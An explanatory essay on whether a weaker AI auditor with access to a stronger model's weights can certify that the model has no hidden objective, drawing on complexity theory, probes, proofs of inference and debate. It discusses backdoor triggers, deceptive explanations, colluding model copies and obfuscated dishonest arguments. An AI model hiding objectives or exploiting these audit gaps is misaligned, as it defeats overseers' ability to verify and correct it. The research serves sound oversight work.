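# Is it easier to check a stronger AI model's internals than to match its capability?

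## What does it mean for a weaker auditor to check a stronger model's internals?

A white-box audit examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model's internals as well as its answers. These models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The internals are the network's weights, which are numbers set during training and then fixed, and its activations, which are numbers it computes for each input on the way to its output. An auditor (a person, a program or another model) may be able to read all these numbers and still be less capable than the target, the model under audit. Researchers disagree about whether such an auditor can reach a sound verdict. Optimists draw on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where many solutions are far easier to check than to find. Sceptics hold that judging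 what a network computes requires understanding it, which takes about as much capability as the network has.

Suppose two rival developers or states agree not to deploy any model that pursues a hidden objective. One side has a new frontier model but will not share the weights, because anyone who has them can copy the model. The other side will not take its word that the model complies. So they choose an older, smaller model that both trust, load it onto sealed hardware with the frontier model's weights, and ask it whether the frontier model has a hidden objective. Only a yes or no leaves the machine, and they then erase the machine's memory.

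Researchers have already proposed or prototyped parts of this arrangement. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a model can serve as a trusted third party if it retains nothing, if information flows only through agreed channels, and if it is trustworthy and capable enough for the task. In one example, a regulator and a company agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and answers only YES or NO. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a similar system and tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The auditing agent gives one of four answers (true, false, unsure or error), so forty questions release at most 80 bits of information. For treaties between states, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list AI auditors as an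 alternative to human inspectors, whose memories nobody can wipe, but they find it unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough.

The need for trust also pushes the two sides towards a weak auditor. Each must be able to confirm which model is running, and Shumailov and colleagues note that on today's sealed hardware this in effect limits them to models with public weights. Rowstron's most private set-up runs a small public model inside the enclosure. The other set-up sends requests to an outside company's frontier model, which then receives some of the data. Rowstron accepts this loss of privacy because the audit depends so heavily on the auditor's capability. In the case above, a second frontier model might also hide an objective of its own.

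### What access to the internals provides

Unlike source code, weights aren't in a form that people wrote and can read. The standard terms for what an auditor can do with a model come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside audits of leading models consisted mostly of sending prompts and reading replies, which is black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything: weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in any number would change the output) and the freedom to train the model further.

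Each of these lets the auditor do something that prompting does not. Gradients guide the search for inputs that make the target misbehave, whereas a black-box auditor has to guess or try many variants. A little further training can bring back abilities that the developer tried to train away. An auditor can also overwrite some activations partway through a computation and see how the output changes, which helps to distinguish a pattern that causes a behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. At best, prompting can produce replies that look free of pandering. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, since the model could hardly adapt to a fact it did not represent.

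Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals improves lie detection. They trained probes, small networks that report one property of a target, on four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They scored the probes by the probability of ranking a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 3,000 labelled transcripts without any activations averaged 0.90. With activations from a single layer, probes reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average.

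So activations carry usable information, but they come with no explanation of what they mean. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, and none of them is labeled. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. The probes show that, even without knowing why, an auditor can sometimes establish something narrower, such as whether a reply is a lie of a familiar type.

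Attempts to find hidden objectives with these tools have had mixed results. Goyal and colleagues describe an auditing game, a test in which one team plants a secret in a model and others look for it. A team with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, and a team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful team also had the data, its success can't be attributed to the weights alone. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator searched for planted behaviours with one extra tool at a time. White-box tools raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of targets and made little difference on another, and even at their best they did worse than the best black-box tools. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports no clear gain for auditing agents from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about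 another model's activations. At least with the tools of 2026, an auditor can have full access to a model's internals and still learn little from them.

### Easy to check, hard to find

The hope that a weak auditor could do better rests on an idea from complexity theory. Theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows with the length of the input, such as the number of digits in a number. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most about n^k steps on an input of length n, for some fixed k. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "feasible". At n = 30, n² is 900, while 2^n, which is not polynomial, is over a billion.

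Factoring shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check one. The simplest way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633 is to divide it by each prime in turn. The first to divide it exactly is the 24th prime, 89, which goes in 97 times. Anyone who is given the 89 can confirm it with one division. The gap grows quickly for larger numbers. For a 200-digit number made of two 100-digit primes, checking the factors by schoolbook multiplication takes about 10,000 one-digit multiplications, while trying the primes in turn would take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster factoring methods exist, but no published one runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

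P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. No certificate can make that algorithm accept a false "yes". For example, "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, and 89 is its certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer doesn't need a certificate. Most theorists believe that NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it. The definition of NP doesn't guarantee that a "no" has a certificate, which matters for auditing because the hoped-for answer to "Is this model hiding anything?" is "no".

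People often picture this as an exchange between two parties. A prover with unlimited computing power finds the certificate, and a verifier limited to polynomial time checks it without having to trust the prover. In interactive proofs, the verifier can also question the prover, which lets it check much more. Rowstron, like Baker and colleagues, borrows the word "Prover" for the party under inspection. It is less clear who would play that role for a frontier model on sealed hardware. The weights alone are only the thing being checked, but the developer could be the prover if it knew what its model was computing and had a way to show it.

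The theory also assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes, but language models do. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024, to check proposed colourings of a thousand small graphs. Each graph had 5 to 25 points, some of them linked, and a colouring was correct if it used three colours and no two linked points shared one. A program can check that in a single pass over the links. The model was right 35 per cent of the time, although it wrote correct code for the check more often than that. Current models are much stronger, but a particular model can still fail at a check that is easy in theory.

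### The two arguments

The optimists' case, which one can call the checking argument, runs as follows.

1. Checking an answer can take far less capability than finding it.
2. To audit a model's internals is to check something: the target has already done its computation, and the auditor only inspects it.
3. Therefore an auditor much less capable than the target can audit its internals.

The sceptics' case, the understanding argument, reaches the opposite conclusion.

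1. To judge whether a computation hides an objective, an auditor must understand the computation.
2. Understanding a computation takes concepts comparable to those it uses and computing power comparable to what it spends.
3. A weaker auditor lacks the concepts, the computing power or both.
4. Therefore a weaker auditor cannot judge whether the target hides an objective.

The checking argument assumes that checking a task is easier than doing it, which is true of some tasks and false of others. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of both in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku solution takes moments to check but much longer to find. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The argument does not show that auditing a model is one of the tasks where checking is easier.

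The argument's second premise seems to me the weaker one. In the example of factoring 8,633, someone supplies the factor 89. The auditor on the sealed hardware receives a few hundred billion numbers and a question, but no indication of where the evidence lies. If it has to search for that evidence, it is no longer just checking, and the comparison with NP doesn't show that its task is easier. The premise would seem much stronger if the developer, the target model or some other process supplied a certificate along with the weights.

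The first premise of the understanding argument is doubtful, because a probe can separate lies from honest replies without understanding either. Some correct judgements therefore require far less than understanding. A sceptic can answer that the probe was right only about the types of lie that somebody had already labelled for it. Goyal and colleagues did find that, with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar type of lie to 0.67 on new ones. On one new type, in which a model picks a wrong answer because its user has stated a harmful purpose, probes on two of the target models did no better than chance. This weakens the checking argument, because a deliberately hidden objective is likely to be of an unfamiliar type. But it does not support the second premise of the understanding argument, which requires comparable concepts and comparable computing power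 as if they came together.

### Weaker in what?

Both arguments involve a weaker auditor without specifying how the auditor is weaker. "Capability" can mean at least three things here, and an auditor can lack one while having plenty of another.

Computing power is the number of operations the auditor can carry out in the time it has, and the only one of the three that P and NP concern. The smallest probes in the lie-detection experiment had 1,200 parameters, about 60 million times fewer than the largest target. Making the probes 25 times larger raised their average score on new types of lie by only 0.03, so within that range, their small size was not what limited their performance. But the probes benefited from the heavy computation the target had already done to produce the activations they read.

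Knowledge is the facts, concepts and skills the auditor brings. An auditor with plenty of compute but no understanding of cryptography might read a plan to weaken an encryption scheme and see nothing wrong. An older model is likely to be at a disadvantage, because its training stopped earlier and may not have covered ideas that the target uses. The verifier in complexity theory doesn't have this problem, because it is given a complete rule for what counts as a valid certificate.

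Two networks have similar internal representations to the degree that they encode the same things in the same way. *Position* (2025), which urges frontier labs to release small "analog" versions of their models, cites work in which researchers developed safety interventions on small models and transferred them to larger ones. It attributes the transfer to similar representations. If this similarity also helps with auditing, a small model from the target's family might read the target's activations better than a more powerful model from a different family.

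The two rivals therefore have to choose between an auditor that closely resembles the target and one that both sides are more likely to accept. The auditor with representations closest to the target's would probably be a small model distilled from it, that is, trained to imitate it. But the target's developer would have to make that model, and the other side would have little reason to trust it. An old public model is easier to agree on, but it has less computing power than the target and probably less knowledge, and neither side knows in advance how similar its representations are to the target's.

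## When is checking easier than finding, and which kind of claim does an audit make?

The checking argument's first premise is that checking an answer can take far less capability than finding it. Factoring and sudoku are examples, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people draw such examples from NP, which by definition contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. P ≠ NP would mean only that some of those answers are hard to find. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth calls this "a less impressive claim" than the slogan that verification is easier than generation. Before applying that narrower claim to auditing, someone would have to show that an audit's verdict is easy to check.

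Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no program can determine, for every program, whether that program halts. Suppose some program H could. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's output. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "never halts", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

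Several readers objected that Wentworth had switched tasks. In factoring, the finder and the checker work on the same number, whereas in the halting example the generator writes whatever program it likes and the checker has to handle any program. The objection is fair as a point about P and NP, but an audit resembles the halting example, because the developer produces a network and the auditor has to establish something about it. One commenter's example is even closer to an audit. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, short of factoring it. The person who made the number could prove this by handing over the primes, but the developer of a neural network usually has nothing comparable to hand over.

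### Sending back what one can't check

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a verifier doesn't have to judge every case. If someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, someone asked for a program that halts might submit one that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The verifier can ask for another program without settling whether arithmetic is consistent. It will do well enough if it recognises some halting programs, such as those with no loops.

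Wentworth answered that the problem returns when there is an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the verifier. For instance, it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but said that a correct report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm, and that AI systems could do the reporting. When Christiano asked for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm, Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice such holes. Christiano responded that one can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software an attacker can always prove a flaw is real by carrying out the attack. Christiano had also looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and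 thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

An auditor who receives one finished network can refuse to approve it. If the two rivals agreed not to deploy unverified models, a developer would gain nothing by submitting one that nobody can check. Asking for another network is less useful. A programmer who wants a program that obviously halts can leave out the loops, but a developer doesn't write a network's weights, and a second training run would most likely produce a network as opaque as the first. An auditor that rejected everything it couldn't check might have to reject every frontier model, honest or not. Another commenter's version of Christiano's reply seems more promising for audits. In that version, the verifier accepts a program only with a proof that it halts, and returns any proof that is too hard to follow. In an audit, the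 developer would then have to supply the evidence.

A further comment on the post answers part of Wentworth's objection. The halting result rules out a method that works for all programs, but an audit concerns only one network. For any single program, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts, even if nobody knows which. Networks are also more limited than programs in general. They do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word they produce and accept inputs only up to a fixed length, so an auditor with unlimited time could try every input.

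But checking can also lose its advantage when time is unlimited. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared programs that find true statements about other programs with programs that check given statements. They proved that the two problems are equivalent when the list of possible statements is finite. A checker can find the true statements by going through the list and keeping those that pass.

So the halting example can't show that auditing a network is impossible. Auditing could still take far too much computation, even with only one network to judge. Factoring the product of two very large primes is hard even when there is only one such product. The auditor also can't choose which network it judges, and a developer who knows how the auditor works can look for a network on which that method fails.

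### Proving a trigger and proving its absence

How easy a check is depends a good deal on what the auditor is trying to confirm. Suppose the auditor is worried about a hidden trigger, an input that makes the model misbehave. One example is enough to prove the existential claim that a trigger exists, but no single example can prove the universal claim that none exists, because that claim covers every input.

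Claims about whether a program halts divide in the same way. "This program halts" means that it stops after some number of steps. The newsletter Computer Things points out that anyone given that number can check the claim by running the program for that many steps, although the number may be enormous. "This program never halts" is a claim about every number of steps, so no run of any length can confirm it.

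The counterpart of NP for universal claims is coNP, which contains the questions for which every true "no" has a short certificate. "Does this network have a trigger?" is in NP, provided that misbehaviour is easy to recognise, because the trigger itself is the certificate for "yes". If the question were also in coNP, every network without a trigger would have a short certificate showing that it has none. But networks can implement any logic circuit, which makes the trigger question as hard as any in NP. Short certificates for all clean networks would therefore mean that NP and coNP were the same class, which most theorists doubt.

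Some universal claims have short certificates. For example, the pair 89 and 97 certifies that no whole number from 2 to 88 divides 8,633. A checker multiplies them to get 8,633 and confirms that both are prime. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, this rules out all 87 candidates without trying any of them. An auditor would need a similar fact about networks, one that lets a short check rule out every case.

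Suppose a network takes a 100-bit input, about as much as twelve typed characters, and exactly one input triggers it. An auditor who is given the trigger can confirm it with one run, but ruling out triggers by testing alone requires trying all 2^100 inputs, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A billion computers, each running the network a billion times a second, would need about 40,000 years. Testing a trillion random inputs would have less than a one in a quintillion chance of finding the trigger. Real models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

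Testing works better against common failures. If one input in a million were a trigger, three million random tests would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. A clean result would be good evidence that triggers are rare among inputs like those the auditor tried. Some researchers hope to estimate much rarer failures from a network's structure. But anyone who plants a trigger will make it rare. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said of software in general, in a remark quoted in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

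Access to the weights can reduce the number of inputs an auditor has to test. Suppose that in the 100-bit network every weight leading from 80 of the input bits is zero, so that those bits never affect the output. The auditor can confirm this by inspecting the weights, and then has to test only the 2^20 settings of the other 20 bits. That is about a million runs, which a laptop could complete. The zeros and the test results together prove the universal claim, which an auditor without the weights could not have done. The checking argument depends on white-box access providing this kind of advantage, but it does so here only because I made most of the network's inputs irrelevant.

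### Which claims audits have supported

The two rivals need to establish a universal claim, that the new model has no hidden objective it would act on in any situation, including situations neither side has imagined. Most auditing successes so far have established existential claims, that something hidden is present. In both the auditing game and *AuditBench*, the researchers had planted what the auditor was looking for and could confirm a correct answer at once. Finding something planted doesn't show that an auditor could certify a clean model.

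A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose an auditor finds hidden behaviours 47 per cent of the time, about the *AuditBench* investigator's rate with white-box tools on one group of targets, and never accuses a clean model. Suppose both sides initially put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 50 per cent. If the auditor reports nothing, they should lower that estimate to about 35 per cent. If the auditor reports a hidden behaviour, they should raise it to 100 per cent.

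Better searching would help, but by itself it might never show that no problems remain. One commenter asked Christiano when anyone would have reason to believe that nothing is left, if an AI system points out a problem, the developer fixes it, and the system looks again. A clean report is convincing only if the searcher would probably have found a problem if there were one. Showing this requires knowing where problems could hide, as well as having a record of what the searcher has found before.

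An auditor could run a lie-detection probe on each reply the model gives, without surveying all possible inputs. But relying on the probe means assuming that it would detect a lie on any input, which is a universal claim about the probe. The fall in scores on unfamiliar types of lie is a reason to doubt that claim.

For some purposes, existential evidence may be enough. Christiano argued that people can safely delegate work to AI systems if fraud has a "meaningful probability of being caught", even if much of it escapes. The same reasoning could apply to the agreement between the rivals. A developer with much to lose from exposure might not risk a 47 per cent chance of it. But deterrence works only on a developer that knows about the hidden objective, so it would not help if the objective arose during training without the developer's knowledge.

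### When nobody can write the test

Even an existential claim is easy to check only if the auditor can recognise misbehaviour. A trigger that makes the model print a forbidden sentence is easy to confirm. But if the trigger makes the model write code with a subtle security flaw, the auditor may run the model on the right input, read the code and miss the flaw.

A commenter on Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* makes this point more broadly, arguing that most real-world problems aren't in NP because nobody can write down the test that a solution has to pass. A person choosing a fridge can't specify a procedure that accepts only the fridge that best serves their long-term values. With outsourced code, formally specifying what the buyer wants can take as much work as writing the code. Another commenter replies that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the complexity-theory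 sense, because nobody can describe a procedure that would solve it given enough time. Such a procedure can be described even for a very hard mathematical problem, such as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

The reply seems right, and it matters for the two rivals because "Does this model have a hidden objective?" may be more like the fridge example than factoring. By contrast, "Does any input make this model reveal a given password?" is a well-defined question. The two sides have to agree on what counts as a hidden objective before anyone can say whether an audit for one belongs in NP, in coNP or in neither.

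A precise test can also take a lot of work. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) analyses procedures that translate each question of one type into a question of another type with the same answer. Verifying such a procedure means showing that it is right on every input, which adds a "for all" to whatever the two types of question already involve. Audits can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a plan counts as dangerous if it would succeed against every available defence. "Some input makes the model produce a dangerous plan" is then a claim about one input and every defence. Showing the auditor the input and the plan does not prove this claim, because the auditor still has to check the plan against every defence.

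### What a proof about P and NP would change

P versus NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. AI systems had settled two related questions that autumn. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

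That result doesn't change the figure of 2^100 in the example above. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that it gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A network would have the same problem, since a standard translation introduces variables for the intermediate steps of the computation as well as for the 100 input bits. The algorithm is also impractical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

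In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. They showed that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle P ≠ NP, because computation with additions and multiplications alone may be much weaker than computation in general. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime. But Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent and thought a proof might come within days or not for a year or more.

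Most theorists already assume that P ≠ NP, and a proof wouldn't show that an audit's verdict is easier to check than to find. Nor would it show that universal claims lack short certificates, because P could differ from NP even if NP and coNP were the same. It would also concern the hardest cases as inputs grow without limit. As Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), P ≠ NP is compatible with software that works well on the problems people care about. Even if P ≠ NP, then, an auditor might do well on the networks that developers actually train, or badly on all of them.

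A proof that P = NP could matter more. Every question in coNP would then be in P too, so an auditor with a fast enough algorithm could either find a trigger or establish that there was none, without a certificate from anyone. The weaker auditor would succeed because finding had become feasible as well, which is not the reason the checking argument gives. Fortnow points out that the algorithm might be too slow to use, in which case auditors would be no better off. Even a fast algorithm would need a precise definition of the misbehaviour to look for.

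## How can a weak verifier check a strong prover, and does this carry over to a network's internals?

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier can question the prover and choose its tests at random. By doing both, it can check even universal claims.

In the simplest example, the verifier needs only randomness. Suppose a prover supplies three 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, A, B and C, and claims that A times B equals C. Multiplying A by B in the schoolbook way takes 10^12 multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that needs far fewer. The verifier draws a list r of 10,000 random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. Each of these three products takes 10^8 multiplications, so the test takes 3 × 10^8 in total, less than a three-thousandth as many as multiplying A by B.

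The two answers always match if C is right, and differ at least half the time if C has even one wrong entry. Suppose the wrong entry is in row 5 and column 8, and take two lists that differ only in their eighth number. Switching from one list to the other changes row 5 of the two answers by different amounts, so the answers can't match for both lists. Every possible list belongs to one such pair, so the answers match for at most half of all lists. Twenty tests with fresh lists reduce the chance of missing the error to below one in a million, with less than 1 per cent of the work of recomputing C.

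The verifier confirms that all 100 million entries of C are right without computing any of them. But it must receive C before it draws r, because a supplier who knew r in advance could prepare a wrong C that passes.

### Questioning the prover

Freivalds' verifier still has to read all the numbers, but a verifier that can question the prover can check a claim about more cases than anyone could list. The standard method is the sum-check protocol, in which the prover claims to know the total of a formula's values over every setting of its variables.

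One example is the formula x1·x2 + x3, where each variable is 0 or 1. Over the eight possible settings, x1·x2 equals 1 twice and x3 equals 1 four times, so the formula's values add up to 6. The two parties do their arithmetic modulo a prime, say 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. An honest exchange could go like this.

1. The prover claims a total of 6. It also sends the total with x1 left open, which is 2X + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 6.
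2. The verifier picks a random value for x1, say 5. The formula 2X + 2 gives 12, so the prover must now show that 5·x2 + x3 totals 12 over the four settings of x2 and x3. It sends 10X + 1, with x2 left open, and the verifier confirms that 1 and 11 add up to 12.
3. The verifier picks 7 for x2, which gives 71. The prover sends X + 35, and 35 and 36 add up to 71.
4. The verifier picks 20 for x3, which gives 55. It then works out the original formula once for itself: 5·7 + 20 is 55, so it accepts.

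Now suppose the prover claims a total of 7. It can't send 2X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so it sends, say, 3X + 2. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one value of X, here 0, so unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover must defend another false total. If the verifier picks 5, for example, the prover must defend 17 when the truth is 12. It then has to lie again, and at the end the verifier computes the formula itself, which exposes any remaining lie. The prover has three chances to escape, each at most 1 in 101, so the lie succeeds no more than 3 per cent of the time. With a prime near 2^61, the limit is about one in a quintillion.

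With three variables, the verifier could have added up the eight values itself. With 100 variables, there are 2^100 values to add, but the verifier reads only 100 short formulas and evaluates the original formula once.

Two properties of such a protocol matter for an audit. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that a false claim almost always fails. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines soundness to hold for any prover, so the verifier doesn't need to judge whether the prover is honest.

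Adi Shamir proved the general result, IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning a prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so a verifier can check universal claims through interaction. The earlier network with a 100-bit input and a possible hidden trigger can be translated into a formula by writing AND as a product and NOT as one minus the value, with extra variables for the intermediate steps. The formula equals 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. The network therefore has no trigger exactly when the formula's values sum to 0, which sum-check can establish if the prime is larger than the number of possible inputs. It remains doubtful that every clean network has a short certificate. Sum-check doesn't provide one,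 because the verifier accepts a tiny risk of error and the prover can't write down its answers before it learns the random numbers.

The difficulty is that, unless somebody finds a shortcut, an honest prover has to sum the formula over at least 2^100 settings, which is no easier than testing every input. The protocol behind IP = PSPACE lets only the verifier avoid that work.

### Proving that a network ran

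The prover's work is manageable when the claim concerns a single run. A network's answer to one input comes from a fixed series of matrix multiplications and simpler steps, and whoever ran the network has every intermediate number. Cryptographers have built proof systems for such claims, called proofs of inference, but they are slow. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed one, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. It took 388 seconds to prove one run and 2.4 seconds to verify the proof.

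Their own scheme saves time by checking only a sample of the computation. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short digest that fixes them without revealing them. The server that runs the model commits to all its activations in the same way. The client then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The server reveals that neuron's activation, the weights leading into it and the activations of the neurons that feed it, and the client recomputes the neuron. The client then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took about 12, with a proof of roughly 3.4 megabytes. The researchers also considered checking isolated neurons, but the activations of different models diverged mainly in the later layers, so an isolated check could easily land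 where the models agreed.

Sampling paths weakens soundness. The formal result covers a server that secretly runs a different model and reports that model's activations truthfully. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations by gradient search, and every forgery failed on all of about 3.5 million sampled paths. But a server that can cheat in any way could alter a single neuron in one layer, and a random path would detect the change with probability at most one in the layer's width. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 12,000 paths. They leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

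For the two rivals, a proof of inference would be useful after the audit, as evidence that the deployed model is the one the auditor examined. Otherwise, a company could show the auditor a harmless model and serve its users another. But a network with a hidden objective passes this test as easily as one without. The proof shows that the stated weights turned a certain input into a certain output, without showing what the computation means. An auditor with the weights and enough hardware could learn the same thing by rerunning the network.

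### Who would be the prover?

Proofs of inference work because the claim is formal, some party acts as prover, that party can produce the evidence, and the verifier carries out its checks exactly. Each of these conditions is hard to meet in an audit for hidden objectives.

Nobody has a formal definition of a hidden objective, but an audit can instead be described as a computation that consults human judgement at certain steps, for example by asking a reviewer whether a plan is deceptive. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult a black box such as a human expert. In the sum-check example, the verifier ended by setting x1 to 5, which worked because the formula had a value there even though x1 was supposed to be 0 or 1. If the variables were instead the bits that encode a question to a reviewer, the verifier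 would have to ask a question whose first bit is 5, and no such question exists.

Unlike a file of weights, a running target model can answer questions, so it could serve as the prover. It has the required capability, and a sound protocol would not require the auditor to trust it. But a model can carry out a computation without being able to describe it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites evidence that a language model's explanation of an answer may not reflect how it reached the answer. Training models to explain themselves might narrow this gap. Even then, an honest target with no hidden objective would need a way to show that it has none.

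A separate interpreting model could study the target and present its findings. The rivals might not trust a powerful interpreter's verdict, but they could let it act as prover if a weak model they both trusted could check its evidence. This seems to me the most attractive version of the checking argument. It needs an interpreter strong enough to find the evidence, and evidence in a form the weak model can check. It is still uncertain whether an explanation of the network could serve as that evidence.

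The developer knows the training data, the training procedure and any trigger its own staff planted. It might prove that a stated procedure produced these weights. Anchuri and colleagues point out that proofs of training could be allowed to take longer than proofs of inference, since training happens rarely. Such a proof would rule out a trigger that someone inserted later by editing the weights, but not an objective that arose during the stated training, which the developer has no special knowledge of.

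Completeness is therefore harder to secure than soundness. A verifier can be sound by rejecting every model that comes without checkable evidence, but it would also reject clean models, because neither an honest developer, nor its model, nor any interpreter known today can produce evidence that a clean model is clean.

The last condition, exact checking, is easy for an ordinary program but harder for a person or a language model. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash made errors on three-colourings, which a few lines of code can check.

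### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to check an informal claim when the judge could never follow the whole argument. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

Their example of counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a very long calculation. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number x, and also states how many of them lie below half of x. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which takes about as many rounds as x has binary digits. The judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge never has to evaluate anything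 strange like x1 = 5, so the final question can also be one that calls for human judgement.

In complexity terms, a judge who hears one statement can settle questions in NP. If an opponent may reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every reply?" With a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result holds even if the judge consults a black box, but it assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on a claim they consider empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their small test, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

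The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them. Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if debaters can lie about the facts they reveal. White-box access could supply facts about a network that debaters can't falsify. A debater could point to an activation or propose an experiment, and the sealed hardware would return the true result.

According to Chen and colleagues, debate also requires that the two systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them be truthful. Two copies of a target with a hidden objective might both have an incentive to keep it hidden. The rivals could instead each supply a debater, with the developer's model defending the target and the other side's model attacking it. The attacker would then have an incentive to expose faults, but it might not be as capable as the defender.

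### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A truthful debater can still lose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

For example, let x be the product of two secret 100-digit primes. Fast tests can show that x isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that it has some. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor, and that would take far more computing power than he has. Alice divides whichever range he picks into smaller ones, and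 they repeat this until he reaches a single number, which almost certainly doesn't divide x.

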